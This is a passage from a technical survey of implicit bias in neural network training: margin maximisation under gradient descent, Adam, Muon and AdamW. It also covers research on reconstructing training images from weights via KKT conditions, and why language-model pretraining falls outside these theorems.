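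Still, margin maximisation is not why these errors are mild. The networks had a perfect threshold before training began. Gradient descent made it worse in the first 25 units of training and had not fully restored it after $10^6$. With other starting biases, training could improve the threshold from the outset, but the final convergence would still be logarithmically slow.

The fixed step size is part of the obstacle. A learning rate that grows as the loss falls, like Lyu and Li's, can cover $e^{100}$ units of time in a feasible number of steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that large steps can overshoot in a non-linear network and permanently switch off a ReLU, and that faster methods may not share the implicit bias of gradient descent. They also think it very unlikely that larger networks converge faster, since a pair of neurons like this one can occur inside them. That is plausible but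 unproved, and the imbalances of many neurons in a wide network might partly cancel.

### Initial scale and depth

The two-neuron network is slow because it remembers its starting weights, which suggests that smaller ones would help. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, worked out how much the starting scale matters in diagonal linear networks. Their network of depth $D$ computes

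$$f(x) = \sum_i \left(u_{+,i}^D - u_{-,i}^D\right) x_i,$$

and all its weights start at the same value $\alpha$. The output is then zero at the start, however large $\alpha$ is. For $D = 2$ this is the earlier model $u_1^2 x_1 + u_2^2 x_2$ with a negative counterpart for each term.

The network is a linear classifier with weights $w_i = u_{+,i}^D - u_{-,i}^D$. For $D = 2$, solving the gradient flow gives

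$$w_i = 2\alpha^2 \sinh(z_i),$$

where the vector $z$ is a combination of the label-times-input vectors with non-negative coefficients. As long as the entries of $z$ are small, $\sinh(z_i)$ is close to $z_i$. The classifier is then itself a combination of the training examples, as in ordinary linear training, and it heads for the SVM solution. This is the *kernel regime*, in which the network behaves like its tangent kernel. Once the entries are large, $\sinh$ grows exponentially and exaggerates the differences between them. The classifier then moves towards the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which is the true limit for $D = 2$.

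A loss of $\epsilon$ requires outputs of about $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, so $\sinh(z_i)$ must be of order $\ln(1/\epsilon)/\alpha^2$. The network therefore stays close to the SVM solution until $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ is comparable to $\alpha^2$. Moroshko and colleagues proved more generally that, for large $\alpha$, the network leaves the kernel regime when $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ reaches $\Theta(\alpha^D)$.

The earlier training example $(2, 1)$ is an extreme case of this. The SVM solution gives the second feature half the weight of the first, while the limit gives it none. For $D = 2$, the loss and the ratio of the weights can both be calculated exactly.

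| Second weight divided by the first | $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ | Loss if $\alpha = 0.1$ | Loss if $\alpha = 1$ | Loss if $\alpha = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $9\alpha^2$ | 0.91 | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-39{,}000}$ |
| 0.05 | $816\alpha^2$ | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $10^{-354}$ | $10^{-3.5\text{ million}}$ |

Moroshko and colleagues found similar figures in simulations with three training examples in three dimensions. With $\alpha = 100$ and two layers, the network began to leave the SVM solution at a loss of about $10^{-8700}$ and came near its limit at about $10^{-4{,}000{,}000}$. With $\alpha = 1$, the network still came near its limit only when the loss had fallen to about $10^{-434}$, which is too small for ordinary floating-point numbers to represent.

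In between, if the support vectors stay the same throughout and $\alpha$ is large, the classifier follows a path of max-margin solutions. The norm that defines the margin changes along this path, from the ordinary length of $w$ to the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The ratio $\alpha^D/\ln(1/\epsilon)$ determines how far along the path the network has come. In the simulations, the classifier leaves the path when the support vectors change. At realistic scales and losses, the norm in a theorem about the limit can therefore be the wrong one for the trained network.

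Small starting weights greatly raise the loss at which training gets close to the limit. The simulations confirmed that $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ scales with $\alpha^D$ even when $\alpha$ is small. For two layers, going from $\alpha = 1$ to $\alpha = 0.1$ divides $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ by 100, so a required loss of $10^{-434}$ becomes one of about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, which any training run can reach. However, training starts slowly because the gradient nearly vanishes when all the weights are close to zero, and more so in deeper networks. The scale can also affect which solution training reaches. In one three-layer example, small starting weights led to a solution that was only locally optimal.

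Greater depth also helps networks get close to the limit. To come within a small distance $\delta$ of the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, a two-layer network needs $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ of order $\alpha^2 e^{1/\delta}$. For deeper networks, the exponential becomes a polynomial in $1/\delta$. Moroshko and colleagues compared depths of 2, 3 and 10 on a dataset where all three have the same limit. With $\alpha^D$ held fixed, the deeper networks came closer to it at the same loss. If $\alpha$ itself is fixed at a value above 1, adding layers also raises $\alpha^D$, which counteracts the benefit of depth.

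### Recovering training images from the weights

Research on privacy provides a different kind of evidence. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) assumed that a trained network roughly satisfies the first KKT condition, which equates the weights $\theta$ with a sum of the gradients of the training examples' margins, weighted by multipliers $\lambda_i$. Given the known weights, they started from random candidate inputs and searched for the inputs $x_i$ and multipliers $\lambda_i$ that bring the two sides of this equation as close together as possible. They penalised negative multipliers and pixel values outside the valid range. They left out the conditions on the margins because the weights approach a KKT point only in direction and the scale of the margin is unknown.

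They had some reason to expect this to work, because each weight supplies one equation and the weights outnumber the pixel values. A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons has about 4.1 million weights for CIFAR-10 inputs, and 500 CIFAR-10 images contain about 1.5 million pixel values.

In a first test, they trained a network of this shape on 20 points on a circle, with alternating labels. The search recovered all 20 points up to a little noise, without assuming anything about where they lay. The usual way of inverting a classifier, which looks for inputs that produce extreme outputs, found only seven.

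They then trained such networks on 500 images, either handwritten digits labelled odd or even, or CIFAR-10 photographs labelled animal or vehicle. A million epochs of training reduced the loss to a few millionths. The networks classified 88.0% of new digits and 77.6% of new photographs correctly. The search recovered dozens of noisy but unmistakable training images from each network. These were the best matches from 100 searches with different settings, and many other candidates ended as noise.

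In theory, examples beyond the margin should not contribute to the weights. Consistent with this, Haim and colleagues got good recoveries only for images close to the margin, although their search did not impose this pattern.

The size of the starting weights also mattered. Haim and colleagues drew the first layer's starting weights with a standard deviation of $10^{-4}$. With the usual larger values, they recovered the training images less well, even from networks trained on only 10 or 50 images. They suspected that smaller starting weights bring the network to the KKT direction sooner, as Moroshko and colleagues had shown for diagonal networks.

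Other results fit the theory less well. Recovery worked about as well on networks trained for only 10,000 epochs, which had training losses of 0.0039 on the photographs and 0.014 on the digits. The digit network still misclassified some of its training images, so Lyu and Li's theorem did not yet apply to it. Haim and colleagues took this as a sign that networks may come close enough to a KKT point much earlier than expected. It could also mean that recovery does not require a network to be very close to one.

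### The same equation without a margin

Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, extended the method to more than two classes. They counted a recovery as good if it scored at least 0.4 on a standard measure of image similarity. They obtained 101 good recoveries from a network trained on 500 photographs in ten classes, and 40 from one trained on 500 photographs in two classes. Their explanation is that more images lie close to some decision boundary when there are more classes.

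Reconstructing training images from a network gets harder as the training set grows. With 10 training images, reconstruction recovered the whole set from networks of quite modest width. With 500, it recovered at most 8% of the images from networks with up to 1,000 neurons per layer. It still recovered some images from a network of width 10,000 trained on 5,000 images. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), which uses the KKT conditions to test whether a given image was in the training set, reconstruction methods of this kind have worked only on training sets of up to a few thousand examples, and mostly on plain fully connected networks.

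The most important result for the question of closeness concerns weight decay. Suppose that training minimises any loss $\ell$ plus a penalty $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, and reaches a point where the gradient is zero. Then

$$\theta = -\frac{1}{\beta} \sum_i \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \Phi}\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i).$$

This has the same form as the first KKT condition, with the derivatives of the loss in place of the multipliers. It holds at every stationary point, even if the loss is not of exponential type. Buzaglo and colleagues used this to recover training images from networks trained with the squared loss, which does not drive the weights to infinity or maximise a margin in the limit.

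With weight decay, Buzaglo and colleagues could also use ordinary starting weights, and they recovered images from a convolutional network. Haim and colleagues had failed to do this, although Lyu and Li's theorem covers convolutional networks. Buzaglo and colleagues concluded that without weight decay, even a million steps may leave a network too far from a KKT point for the method to work.

Weight decay also gives such an equation, and a similar one holds for networks in the kernel regime trained with the squared loss, as *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) notes from earlier work.

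### Many datasets, one set of weights

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that the training data are often not the only solution to the KKT equation, although counting equations and unknowns had suggested they might be. In a two-layer ReLU network, an example's contribution to the equation is a linear function of the input plus a constant, as long as the same neurons stay active. One can therefore replace two examples that have the same label and the same active neurons with a weighted average, or split one example into two that lie on opposite sides of it and share its multiplier between them.

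Suppose, for example, that the inputs are points in the plane but all the training examples lie on the first axis, one of them at $(1, 0)$. At a KKT point, each neuron's incoming weights are a linear combination of the training inputs, so the network ignores the second coordinate. Suppose we replace $(1, 0)$ with $(1, 100)$ and $(1, -100)$, each with half the multiplier. Both new points activate the same neurons and get the same output as the old one, and their second coordinates cancel in the sum that gives each neuron's weights. The false dataset therefore satisfies all four KKT conditions, including those on the margins.

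Refael and colleagues proved that such false datasets exist at any distance from the true one whenever the training inputs do not span the input space. This is always the case when there are fewer examples than input dimensions, as with 500 photographs of 3,072 numbers each. When the data span the space but vary little in some direction, examples can still be split along that direction, but only by a limited distance. The 20 points on the circle span the plane, which may be one reason Haim and colleagues could recover them without prior knowledge.

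To see whether a search ends at false solutions, Refael and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 500 random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, then started searches from spheres of various radii. Every search ended with nearly the same objective value, between 330 and 332, but the recovered points lay further from the training data the more the starting radius differed from 1. They also took the network Haim and colleagues had trained on photographs and adjusted its first-layer biases to make it equivalent to a network trained on shifted pixel values. With a shift of 0.5, the recovered images retained only vague features of a few training images, and with a shift of 5, nothing recognisable remained. Many of the results looked like averages of several photographs, as expected from the merging argument.

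They also argue that networks closer to a KKT point leak less. If the data leave some direction unused, one can provably split an example by a distance inversely proportional to the error in the first KKT condition. This shows that more distant false solutions exist, but not that a search is more likely to end at one. Their experiments varied what the searcher knew, not how long the network was trained. Haim and colleagues reported that more epochs improved the recovered images. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) still describes the theory behind the method as incomplete.

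### Recovery as evidence of closeness

False solutions are a bigger problem for someone trying to steal the data, who cannot tell a real training image from a plausible fake, than for someone testing the KKT theory, who can compare the results with the training set. A search whose only prior information about the images is their pixel range is unlikely to produce dozens of real training images by accident, so those images must have a special role in the equation. Haim and colleagues trained their networks with the logistic loss and small first-layer weights, and for those networks the most natural explanation is that the first KKT condition holds approximately.

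In the two-neuron example above, the weights at time $10^6$ still differ from the nearest combination of the examples' gradients by 13% of their length. This error comes entirely from the starting weights. If they had been 10,000 times smaller, the error would have been below 0.01% by time 100. This suggests why small starting weights help the search, and why weight decay, which shrinks the contribution of the starting weights, can replace them. In deeper networks the gradients change during training, so starting small does not by itself guarantee that the equation holds, but it removes a part of the weights that does not come from the training images.

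Recovery is weaker evidence about the margin. The first condition can hold at a KKT point with a poor margin, and with weight decay it holds at points that need not be KKT points of the max-margin problem. Partial recovery also doesn't show that the whole equation nearly balances. In the sphere experiment, the objective stopped at about 330, which is hard to interpret without knowing the squared length of the weights.

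A more direct test is possible with the training set. When the images are known, the first condition is linear in the multipliers, so finding the best non-negative multipliers is a standard least-squares problem. The remaining error, divided by the length of the weight vector, would measure how nearly the condition holds. The outputs on the training images would show whether the examples with large multipliers are on the margin.

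## Adam, Muon and weight decay: which margin, if any, other training methods maximise

Lyu and Li's theorem covers gradient descent, but engineers train most large networks with Adam, its variant AdamW or, more recently, Muon. These methods compute different steps from the same gradient. Some of them still maximise a margin, but one defined with a different norm of the weights. Adam at a constant learning rate may not maximise the margin for any fixed norm.

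### A margin for every norm

Among all steps of a given size in some norm, *steepest descent* takes the one that lowers the loss fastest. With the ordinary length as the norm, this is gradient descent. Other norms give other methods:

- The largest-coordinate norm of a vector is the largest absolute value among its entries. Once one weight moves by some amount, the others can move by the same amount at no extra cost, so all weights take steps of equal size. This is *sign descent*.
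- The sum norm adds up the absolute values. The best step then changes only the weight with the largest gradient, which is *coordinate descent*.
- The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. If the gradient matrix has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, the step has the direction of $UV^\top$, whose singular values are all equal. This is *spectral descent*.

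*Flavors of Margin* makes the same assumptions as Lyu and Li, including infinitesimal steps, and proves that each method maximises the margin defined by its own norm. As in Lyu and Li's result, every limit direction is that of a KKT point of the max-margin problem, but the problem now uses the norm $\|\cdot\|$ that defines the method.

The proof that the smoothed margin never decreases is shorter than the one for gradient descent. Let $\|g\|_*$ be the largest inner product of $g$ with any vector of norm 1, and let $s$ be the speed of the weights in the chosen norm. Steepest flow has $s = \|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|_*$, and the loss falls at the rate $s^2$. Euler's identity and the definition of $\|\cdot\|_*$ give

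$$L\,\mathcal{L}\ln\tfrac{1}{\mathcal{L}} \;\le\; \langle\theta, -\nabla\mathcal{L}\rangle \;\le\; \|\theta\|\, s.$$

The quantity $\ln\ln(1/\mathcal{L})$ grows at the rate $s^2/(\mathcal{L}\ln(1/\mathcal{L}))$, and therefore at least at the rate $Ls/\|\theta\|$. The norm cannot grow faster than $s$, so $L\ln\|\theta\|$ grows at most at the rate $Ls/\|\theta\|$. The logarithm of the smoothed margin is $\ln\ln(1/\mathcal{L}) - L\ln\|\theta\|$, so the smoothed margin cannot decrease. The argument fails if the steps and the margin are measured in different norms.

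For a linear classifier with the single training example $(2, 1)$, labelled $+1$, gradient descent ends in the direction $(2,1)$, sign descent in $(1,1)$ and coordinate descent in $(1,0)$. On the new input $(1, -1.5)$, the classifier trained by sign descent predicts $-1$ and the other two predict $+1$.

Which margin is useful depends on the task. In one experiment in *Flavors of Margin*, wider two-layer ReLU networks were trained on labels from a small network with few non-zero weights. The sum norm favours sparse weights, so coordinate descent should do best and sign descent worst. Coordinate descent did produce more networks with high test accuracy, but these did not always have larger margins.

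Other runs began with gradient descent and switched to coordinate descent or sign descent as soon as the network fitted the training data. Both switches led to a smaller sum-norm margin than staying with gradient descent. Even so, test accuracy rose slightly after the switch to coordinate descent, and stayed level or fell slightly after the switch to sign descent. Using coordinate descent from the beginning raised it much more. In this task, what a method does before it fits the data seems to matter more than the margin it maximises afterwards.

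*Mirror flow* also changes the geometry, by applying the gradient to a transformed copy of the weights, $\nabla R(\theta)$ for some convex function $R$, instead of to the weights themselves. Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that it also approaches KKT points of a max-margin problem, in which the shape of $R$ at very large weights determines the norm. If the transformed weights are $\operatorname{arcsinh}(\theta_j/\sqrt\lambda)$, the norm is the sum norm for every $\lambda$, but a larger $\lambda$ can make convergence far slower. The two-layer diagonal linear networks of Moroshko and colleagues follow the same rule, with large starting weights causing the slow convergence.

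### From Adam to sign descent, and back to gradient descent

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. If $g$ is the gradient for that weight, each step computes

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}.$$

Common settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero. When the gradient changes slowly, $m$ is close to $g$ and $\sqrt v$ is close to $|g|$, so each step moves every weight by about $\eta$. Adam then resembles sign descent, which suggests it maximises the largest-coordinate margin.

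The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, but it also determines how Adam behaves in the very long run. As the loss goes to zero, $\sqrt v$ eventually becomes much smaller than $\varepsilon$. Adam then divides every gradient by nearly the same number and behaves like gradient descent with momentum.

*Flavors of Margin* observed both stages when it used Adam to train two-layer networks to distinguish two handwritten digits. The largest-coordinate margin rose right after the networks had fitted the data, but later it fell and the ordinary margin slowly began to grow. The second stage required a loss below $10^{-7}$, long after training and test accuracy had levelled off, so few ordinary runs would reach it. Most recent theory therefore sets $\varepsilon$ to zero.

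### The learning rate decides which margin Adam maximises

In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved that Adam without $\varepsilon$ approaches KKT points for the largest-coordinate norm if the learning rate shrinks faster than $t^{1/L-1}$, where $L$ is the order of the network. They assumed that the direction of the weights converges and that the network is smooth, as with squared ReLUs. For plain ReLUs, they needed a further assumption that their experiments appeared to violate.

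The condition on the learning rate is essential. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, studied learning rates proportional to $t^\alpha$ and found three regimes. They assume that each step is infinitesimal and uses the whole training set, that $\beta_1 \le \beta_2$, and that the loss goes to zero while the normalised margin stays above some positive number.

| Exponent $\alpha$ | For $L = 3$ | What Adam maximises |
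|---|---|---|
| below $\frac1L - 1$ | below $-\frac23$ | largest-coordinate margin, for smooth networks whose weights converge in direction |
| from $\frac1L - 1$ to $\frac1L - \frac12$ | from $-\frac23$ to $-\frac16$ | the same margin, if the direction of the gradient converges to one without zero entries |
| above $\frac1L - \frac12$ | above $-\frac16$ | a margin for a weighted length that depends on the training run |

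A constant learning rate has $\alpha = 0$, so any network of order above 2, such as a three-layer network, falls in the last regime. For a two-layer network, the thresholds are $-\frac12$ and 0, so a constant rate lies exactly at the upper end of the middle regime. The resemblance to sign descent in the two-digit experiment is therefore consistent with these results. A rate proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ lies in the middle regime for every order from 2 upwards.

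The mechanism is Adam's memory of past gradients. Let $c = -\ln\beta_2$, the rate at which old squared gradients fade from $v$. In continuous time,

$$e^{ct}\,v(t) = c\int_0^t e^{cs} g(s)^2\, ds.$$

If the right-hand side grows without limit, recent gradients eventually swamp the early ones. If it settles, the early gradients influence the steps forever.

Which happens depends on how fast the loss falls. Gronich and Vardi proved that, for $\alpha > \frac1L - 1$, the logarithm of the loss falls like $-\frac c2 t$ whatever the schedule. If the gradients shrank more slowly, Adam would take full-size steps and make them shrink faster; if they shrank more quickly, $v$ would lag behind and the steps would become tiny. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the loss falls tenfold about every 4,600 steps, much faster than the $1/t$ decay of gradient descent.

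The thresholds then follow from a rough calculation:

1. The margins grow in proportion to $t$, so the norm of the weights grows like $t^{1/L}$ and their speed is of order $t^{1/L-1}$.
2. This speed is the learning rate times $|m|/\sqrt v$, so $|m|/\sqrt v$ must be of order $t^{1/L-1-\alpha}$.
3. The relative growth rate of $e^{ct}v$ is $c\,g^2/v$, which is of the order of that ratio squared, $t^{2(1/L-1-\alpha)}$.
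4. The total growth is finite exactly when this exponent is below $-1$, which means $\alpha > \frac1L - \frac12$.

For a three-layer network with a constant learning rate, the exponent is $-\frac43$ and $e^{ct}v$ converges. With a learning rate of $1/\sqrt t$, the exponent is $-\frac13$ and the influence of the early gradients fades.

In the last regime, each weight's $e^{ct}v$ tends to its own limit $\omega_j$. From then on, Adam acts like gradient descent with momentum and a separate step size for each weight, proportional to $1/\sqrt{\omega_j}$. Its limit directions are those of KKT points of

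$$\min_\theta\; \tfrac12\sum_j \sqrt{\omega_j}\,\theta_j^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i)\ge 1 \;\text{ for all } i.$$

This result covers every network that satisfies the first two assumptions of Lyu and Li, including ReLU networks.

### Why no fixed norm will do

Two runs on the same data can have different $\omega_j$ and so maximise different margins. Gronich and Vardi proved that no single function of the weights accounts for all such runs, even in a linear network with one neuron per layer. Up to a common scale factor, their training set is $(B, 1)$ and $(M, 0)$, both labelled $+1$, with $M > B > 1$.

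If $M$ is large enough, $(M,0)$ ends up with the larger margin, so only $(B,1)$ matters in the limit. The input weights $(u_1, u_2)$ would then converge to the direction $(B, 1)$ under gradient descent and $(1, 1)$ under sign descent. But early in training, $(M, 0)$ can produce large gradients for $u_1$, which raise $\omega_1$ and slow $u_1$ down for the rest of the run. With suitable starting weights and $M$, Adam can end at any direction with $0 < u_1 < u_2$. The first feature may therefore end with hardly any weight, although it is the stronger one in both examples.

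Suppose that some function $R$ replaced the squared norm in the max-margin problem for every run. Each point with $0 < u_1 < u_2$, positive weights in the other layers and output 1 on $(B,1)$ is the limit of some run, so it would be a KKT point. The gradient of $R$ would then be perpendicular to the surface formed by these points at every point, so $R$ would be constant on it. Varying $B$ and the scale of the data extends this to the whole space.

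For wider linear networks, Gronich and Vardi proved only that no non-constant *convex* $R$ exists, which still excludes all squared norms. They did not prove a corresponding result for ReLU networks.

They trained three-layer ReLU networks to classify 1,024 handwritten digits as even or odd, starting from very small weights and continuing to a loss of $10^{-20}$. The largest-coordinate margin was highest with a learning rate of $t^{-0.7}$, lower with $t^{-0.5}$ and $t^{-0.3}$, and small and shrinking with $t^{-0.1}$ and a constant rate. They then used the $\omega_j$ from the end of one run to compute the weighted margin of that run and of four others with different random seeds. The run that supplied the $\omega_j$ had the largest weighted margin with a constant rate, but not with $t^{-0.7}$.

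Restoring $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ and the usual starting weights changed little for most of training. Near the end, the ordinary margin began to rise under the faster-decaying schedules, but the ranking of the schedules by largest-coordinate margin stayed the same.

These results also affect the recovery of training images from a network's weights, which relies on the KKT conditions for the ordinary norm. After training with Adam at a constant learning rate, an attacker would need the weighted conditions, which depend on the $\omega_j$, and these cannot be read from the final weights. Gronich and Vardi leave open whether such an attack is possible.

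### Muon and its approximations

Muon applies spectral descent to a running average of the gradient of each weight matrix. Gronich and Vardi proved that, for smooth networks, it approaches KKT points of the margin maximisation problem whose norm is the largest spectral norm among the layers, under much the same assumptions as for Adam. Engineers often use Muon only for the matrices and Adam for the remaining parameters. The norm is then the larger of the two methods' norms, after multiplying Muon's by the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's, so the choice of learning rates affects which solution training approaches.

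To check this, Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks on 2,048 images of digits, with learning rates proportional to $t^{-0.8}$. Normalised gradient descent reached the highest ordinary margin, Adam and sign descent with momentum reached the highest largest-coordinate margins, and Muon reached the highest spectral margin. This was true for both squared and plain ReLUs.

The theorem assumes that Muon computes $UV^\top$ exactly. That is expensive for large matrices, so the usual implementation approximates it. It divides the averaged gradient $G$ by $\|G\|_F + \varepsilon$, where the Frobenius norm $\|G\|_F$ is the ordinary length of all the entries taken together. It then applies the polynomial

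$$p(s) = 3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5$$

five times to the singular values, to bring them close to 1.

Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that this approximation changes the limit for linear classifiers. With any fixed number of rounds and any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, Muon converges to the direction with the largest ordinary margin, as gradient descent does.

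Tiny singular values never get close to 1, because each round multiplies a very small $s$ by only 3.4445, and five rounds multiply it by about 485. Once $G$ is small enough, the update is close to $485\,G/\varepsilon$, which is a gradient step. The remaining errors have a finite sum, so the weights stay within a bounded distance of a gradient descent path, which does not affect their direction in the limit when the weights grow like $\ln t$.

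How soon this matters depends on $\varepsilon$. At the usual value of $10^{-7}$, the gradient has to shrink well below $2\times10^{-10}$ before five rounds leave its singular values small, which happens only if the network fits its data extremely well. With inputs of length 1 and the usual settings, the proof for the logistic loss also needs a step size below about $10^{-9}$, though the condition for the exponential loss is much milder. The theorem corrects a claim about the limit, but it gives little reason to think that Muon behaves like gradient descent in ordinary runs.

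Removing $\varepsilon$ does not make Muon maximise the spectral margin either. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu considered one example, the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The diagonal entries of the solution have a ratio of 2 when the ordinary margin is largest and 1 when the spectral margin is largest. With $\varepsilon = 0$, five rounds of the polynomial give a ratio of about 0.62, so Muon maximises neither margin.

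Training again maximises the spectral margin if the approximation improves over time. With the gentler polynomial $\frac32 s - \frac12 s^3$ and a fixed $\varepsilon$, increasing the number of rounds like $\ln t$ is enough. The formula for this gives 69 rounds at step one million.

### The squared loss and a single ReLU

Before researchers ruled out a fixed regulariser for Adam, *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) did so for gradient flow on one neuron, $\max(0, w\cdot x)$, started from zero. The paper shows that if training always finds a solution that minimises a function $R(w)$ among those with zero loss, then $R$ must be constant except possibly at $w = 0$.

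Their example has three training inputs, $(3,-1,0)$ with target 16, $(4,2,0)$ with target 18, and $(0,\gamma,\gamma)$ with target 0. Every $w = (5,-1,s)$ with $s \le 0$ fits all three, and the shortest of these has $s = 0$. Early in training, the neuron is active on the third input, so the loss pushes the third weight down. Once the neuron switches off on that input, the third weight stops changing. It stops near $-0.04$ for $\gamma = 1$ and near $-0.21$ for $\gamma = 5$. Any valid $R$ would have to take the same value at all these stopping points. Rotating and rescaling the data extends this to the whole space.

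As in Adam's last regime, an example that no longer affects training has permanently changed the weights. Under gradient flow with an exponential-type loss, the weights would grow enough to make this change negligible, but with the squared loss they stay finite.

The ordinary norm is still a good approximate description of gradient flow's solution. At $\gamma = 5$, the solution is less than 0.1% longer than the shortest one. Vardi and Shamir also proved that gradient flow from zero never ends at a solution more than twice as long as the shortest, because the flow never moves further from any zero-loss solution. No comparable approximation exists for Adam in the two-example construction, where its limit can have almost any ratio of $u_1$ to $u_2$ below 1.

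### Weight decay and the regularisation path

With weight decay, the weights of a homogeneous network no longer grow forever. Suppose that training minimises the average logistic loss plus $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, proved that the normalised margin of the global minimum tends to the largest possible value as $\lambda$ goes to zero. This holds for homogeneous networks of any depth and width. For small $\lambda$ the objective is roughly

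$$e^{-\bar\gamma\|\theta\|^L} + \lambda\|\theta\|^2,$$

so a direction with a larger normalised margin $\bar\gamma$ can reach the same loss with shorter weights.

In the two-parameter model $u_1^2x_1 + u_2^2x_2$ with the example $(2,1)$, exponential loss and weight decay with any $\lambda < 2$, the global minimum has $u_2 = 0$ and $u_1^2 = \frac12\ln(2/\lambda)$, so it lies exactly in the max-margin direction. Gradient flow from $(1,1)$ satisfies $u_2 = \sqrt{u_1}\,e^{-\lambda t}$. For $\lambda = 0.001$, it comes within 1° of the max-margin direction at about $t = 3{,}700$, with a loss near 0.0005. Without weight decay, the weights were still 18° away at a loss of $e^{-171}$.

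This model has only one example and no bad minima that a generic start would reach. In general, training may not find the global minimum that Wei and colleagues' theorem describes. In Vardi and colleagues' construction, for instance, weight decay would shrink the inactive ReLU neuron's weights to zero without making it active. Wei and colleagues did prove that a noisy form of gradient flow finds the global minimum in polynomial time for infinitely wide two-layer networks, but they had to exclude plain ReLUs.

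They also showed that the margin can matter for prediction. In their example, only two of $d$ input coordinates carry information. For positive labels the first is $\pm1$ and the second is 0, and for negative labels it is the other way round. The remaining coordinates are coin flips. A two-layer network at the regularised global minimum learns this rule from a number of examples proportional to $d$, while classifiers based on the network's tangent kernel need on the order of $d^2$. In a separate simulation with large starting weights, weight decay raised both the margin and the test accuracy. It also moved the network out of the kernel regime, so the simulation does not show which of these changes improved the accuracy. (Weight decay has a role in delayed generalisation too, as the modular-addition experiments will show.)

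AdamW applies weight decay differently. It does not add a penalty to the loss but shrinks the weights directly, by $\eta\lambda\theta$ at each step. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that if AdamW converges, it converges to a KKT point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\theta_j| \le \tfrac1\lambda \;\text{ for all } j.$$

They assumed a smooth loss, the full training set at each step, $\beta_1 \le \beta_2$, and learning rates that never increase but have an infinite sum. Sign descent with weight decay shows where the limits on the weights come from. Its update, $\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\theta - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, moves every weight a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the way towards either $1/\lambda$ or $-1/\lambda$.

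For a homogeneous network that can fit its data, this leads back to the largest-coordinate margin. If $\theta$ minimises the exponential loss within these bounds, its normalised margin is within $\lambda^L\ln n$ of the largest possible one, where $n$ is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, $L = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the difference is at most 0.007. The conclusion also holds at a constant learning rate, where plain Adam has no fixed norm. With weight decay the gradient does not vanish in the limit, so the early gradients can fade from Adam's average $v$. But a KKT point need not be the minimum, and convergence can be slow. At $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\eta = 3\times10^{-4}$, the pull towards $\pm1/\lambda$ acts over roughly 33,000 steps.

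### Language models that never fit their data

Most of these theorems apply only after a network has fitted its training set, but language-model pretraining commonly stops far from that point. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one), and the loss threshold applies to the sum over all tokens, so for a billion tokens the average loss would have to fall below about $10^{-9}$. Often no weights can achieve this. For example, if two documents begin with different words, the model can't predict both words with near-certainty, because there is no earlier text to distinguish the documents.

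Pretraining also makes few passes over its data. According to the review of earlier work in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a modest amount of repetition is nearly as good as fresh text, but the benefit fades, and more passes and larger models can lead to overfitting unless weight decay is much stronger than usual. Even studies of repetition use far fewer passes than the 10,000 in Lyu and Li's experiments. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) covers models with up to a billion parameters and repeats the data at most 15 times. In Wang and Kanamori's *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 520-million-parameter model reached a better loss with 8 repetitions of a mathematical corpus than with 16.

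Fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller and more specialised dataset, can repeat its data more often. But *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites the example of the language model Olmo 3, which was fine-tuned with only two passes over more than 2 million samples.

If the network does not fit the training data, the margin is negative and the argument that it must grow does not apply. Other assumptions fail as well. Transformers with standard normalisation and softmax attention are not homogeneous, weight decay keeps the norm bounded, and each step uses a small batch of text instead of the full training set. Gronich and Vardi note, citing earlier work, that even in linear models, dividing the data into fixed batches can change Adam's implicit bias.

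Unlike the other results, Xie and Li's theorem does not require the model to fit its data. It still assumes full batches and convergence, and a pretraining run of limited length may not converge. If no weight ends at $\pm1/\lambda$, the KKT conditions require only that the gradient of the loss is zero, so the largest-coordinate norm has no effect on which solution AdamW finds.

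## High-dimensional data: KKT points that provably generalise, and their weakness to small perturbations

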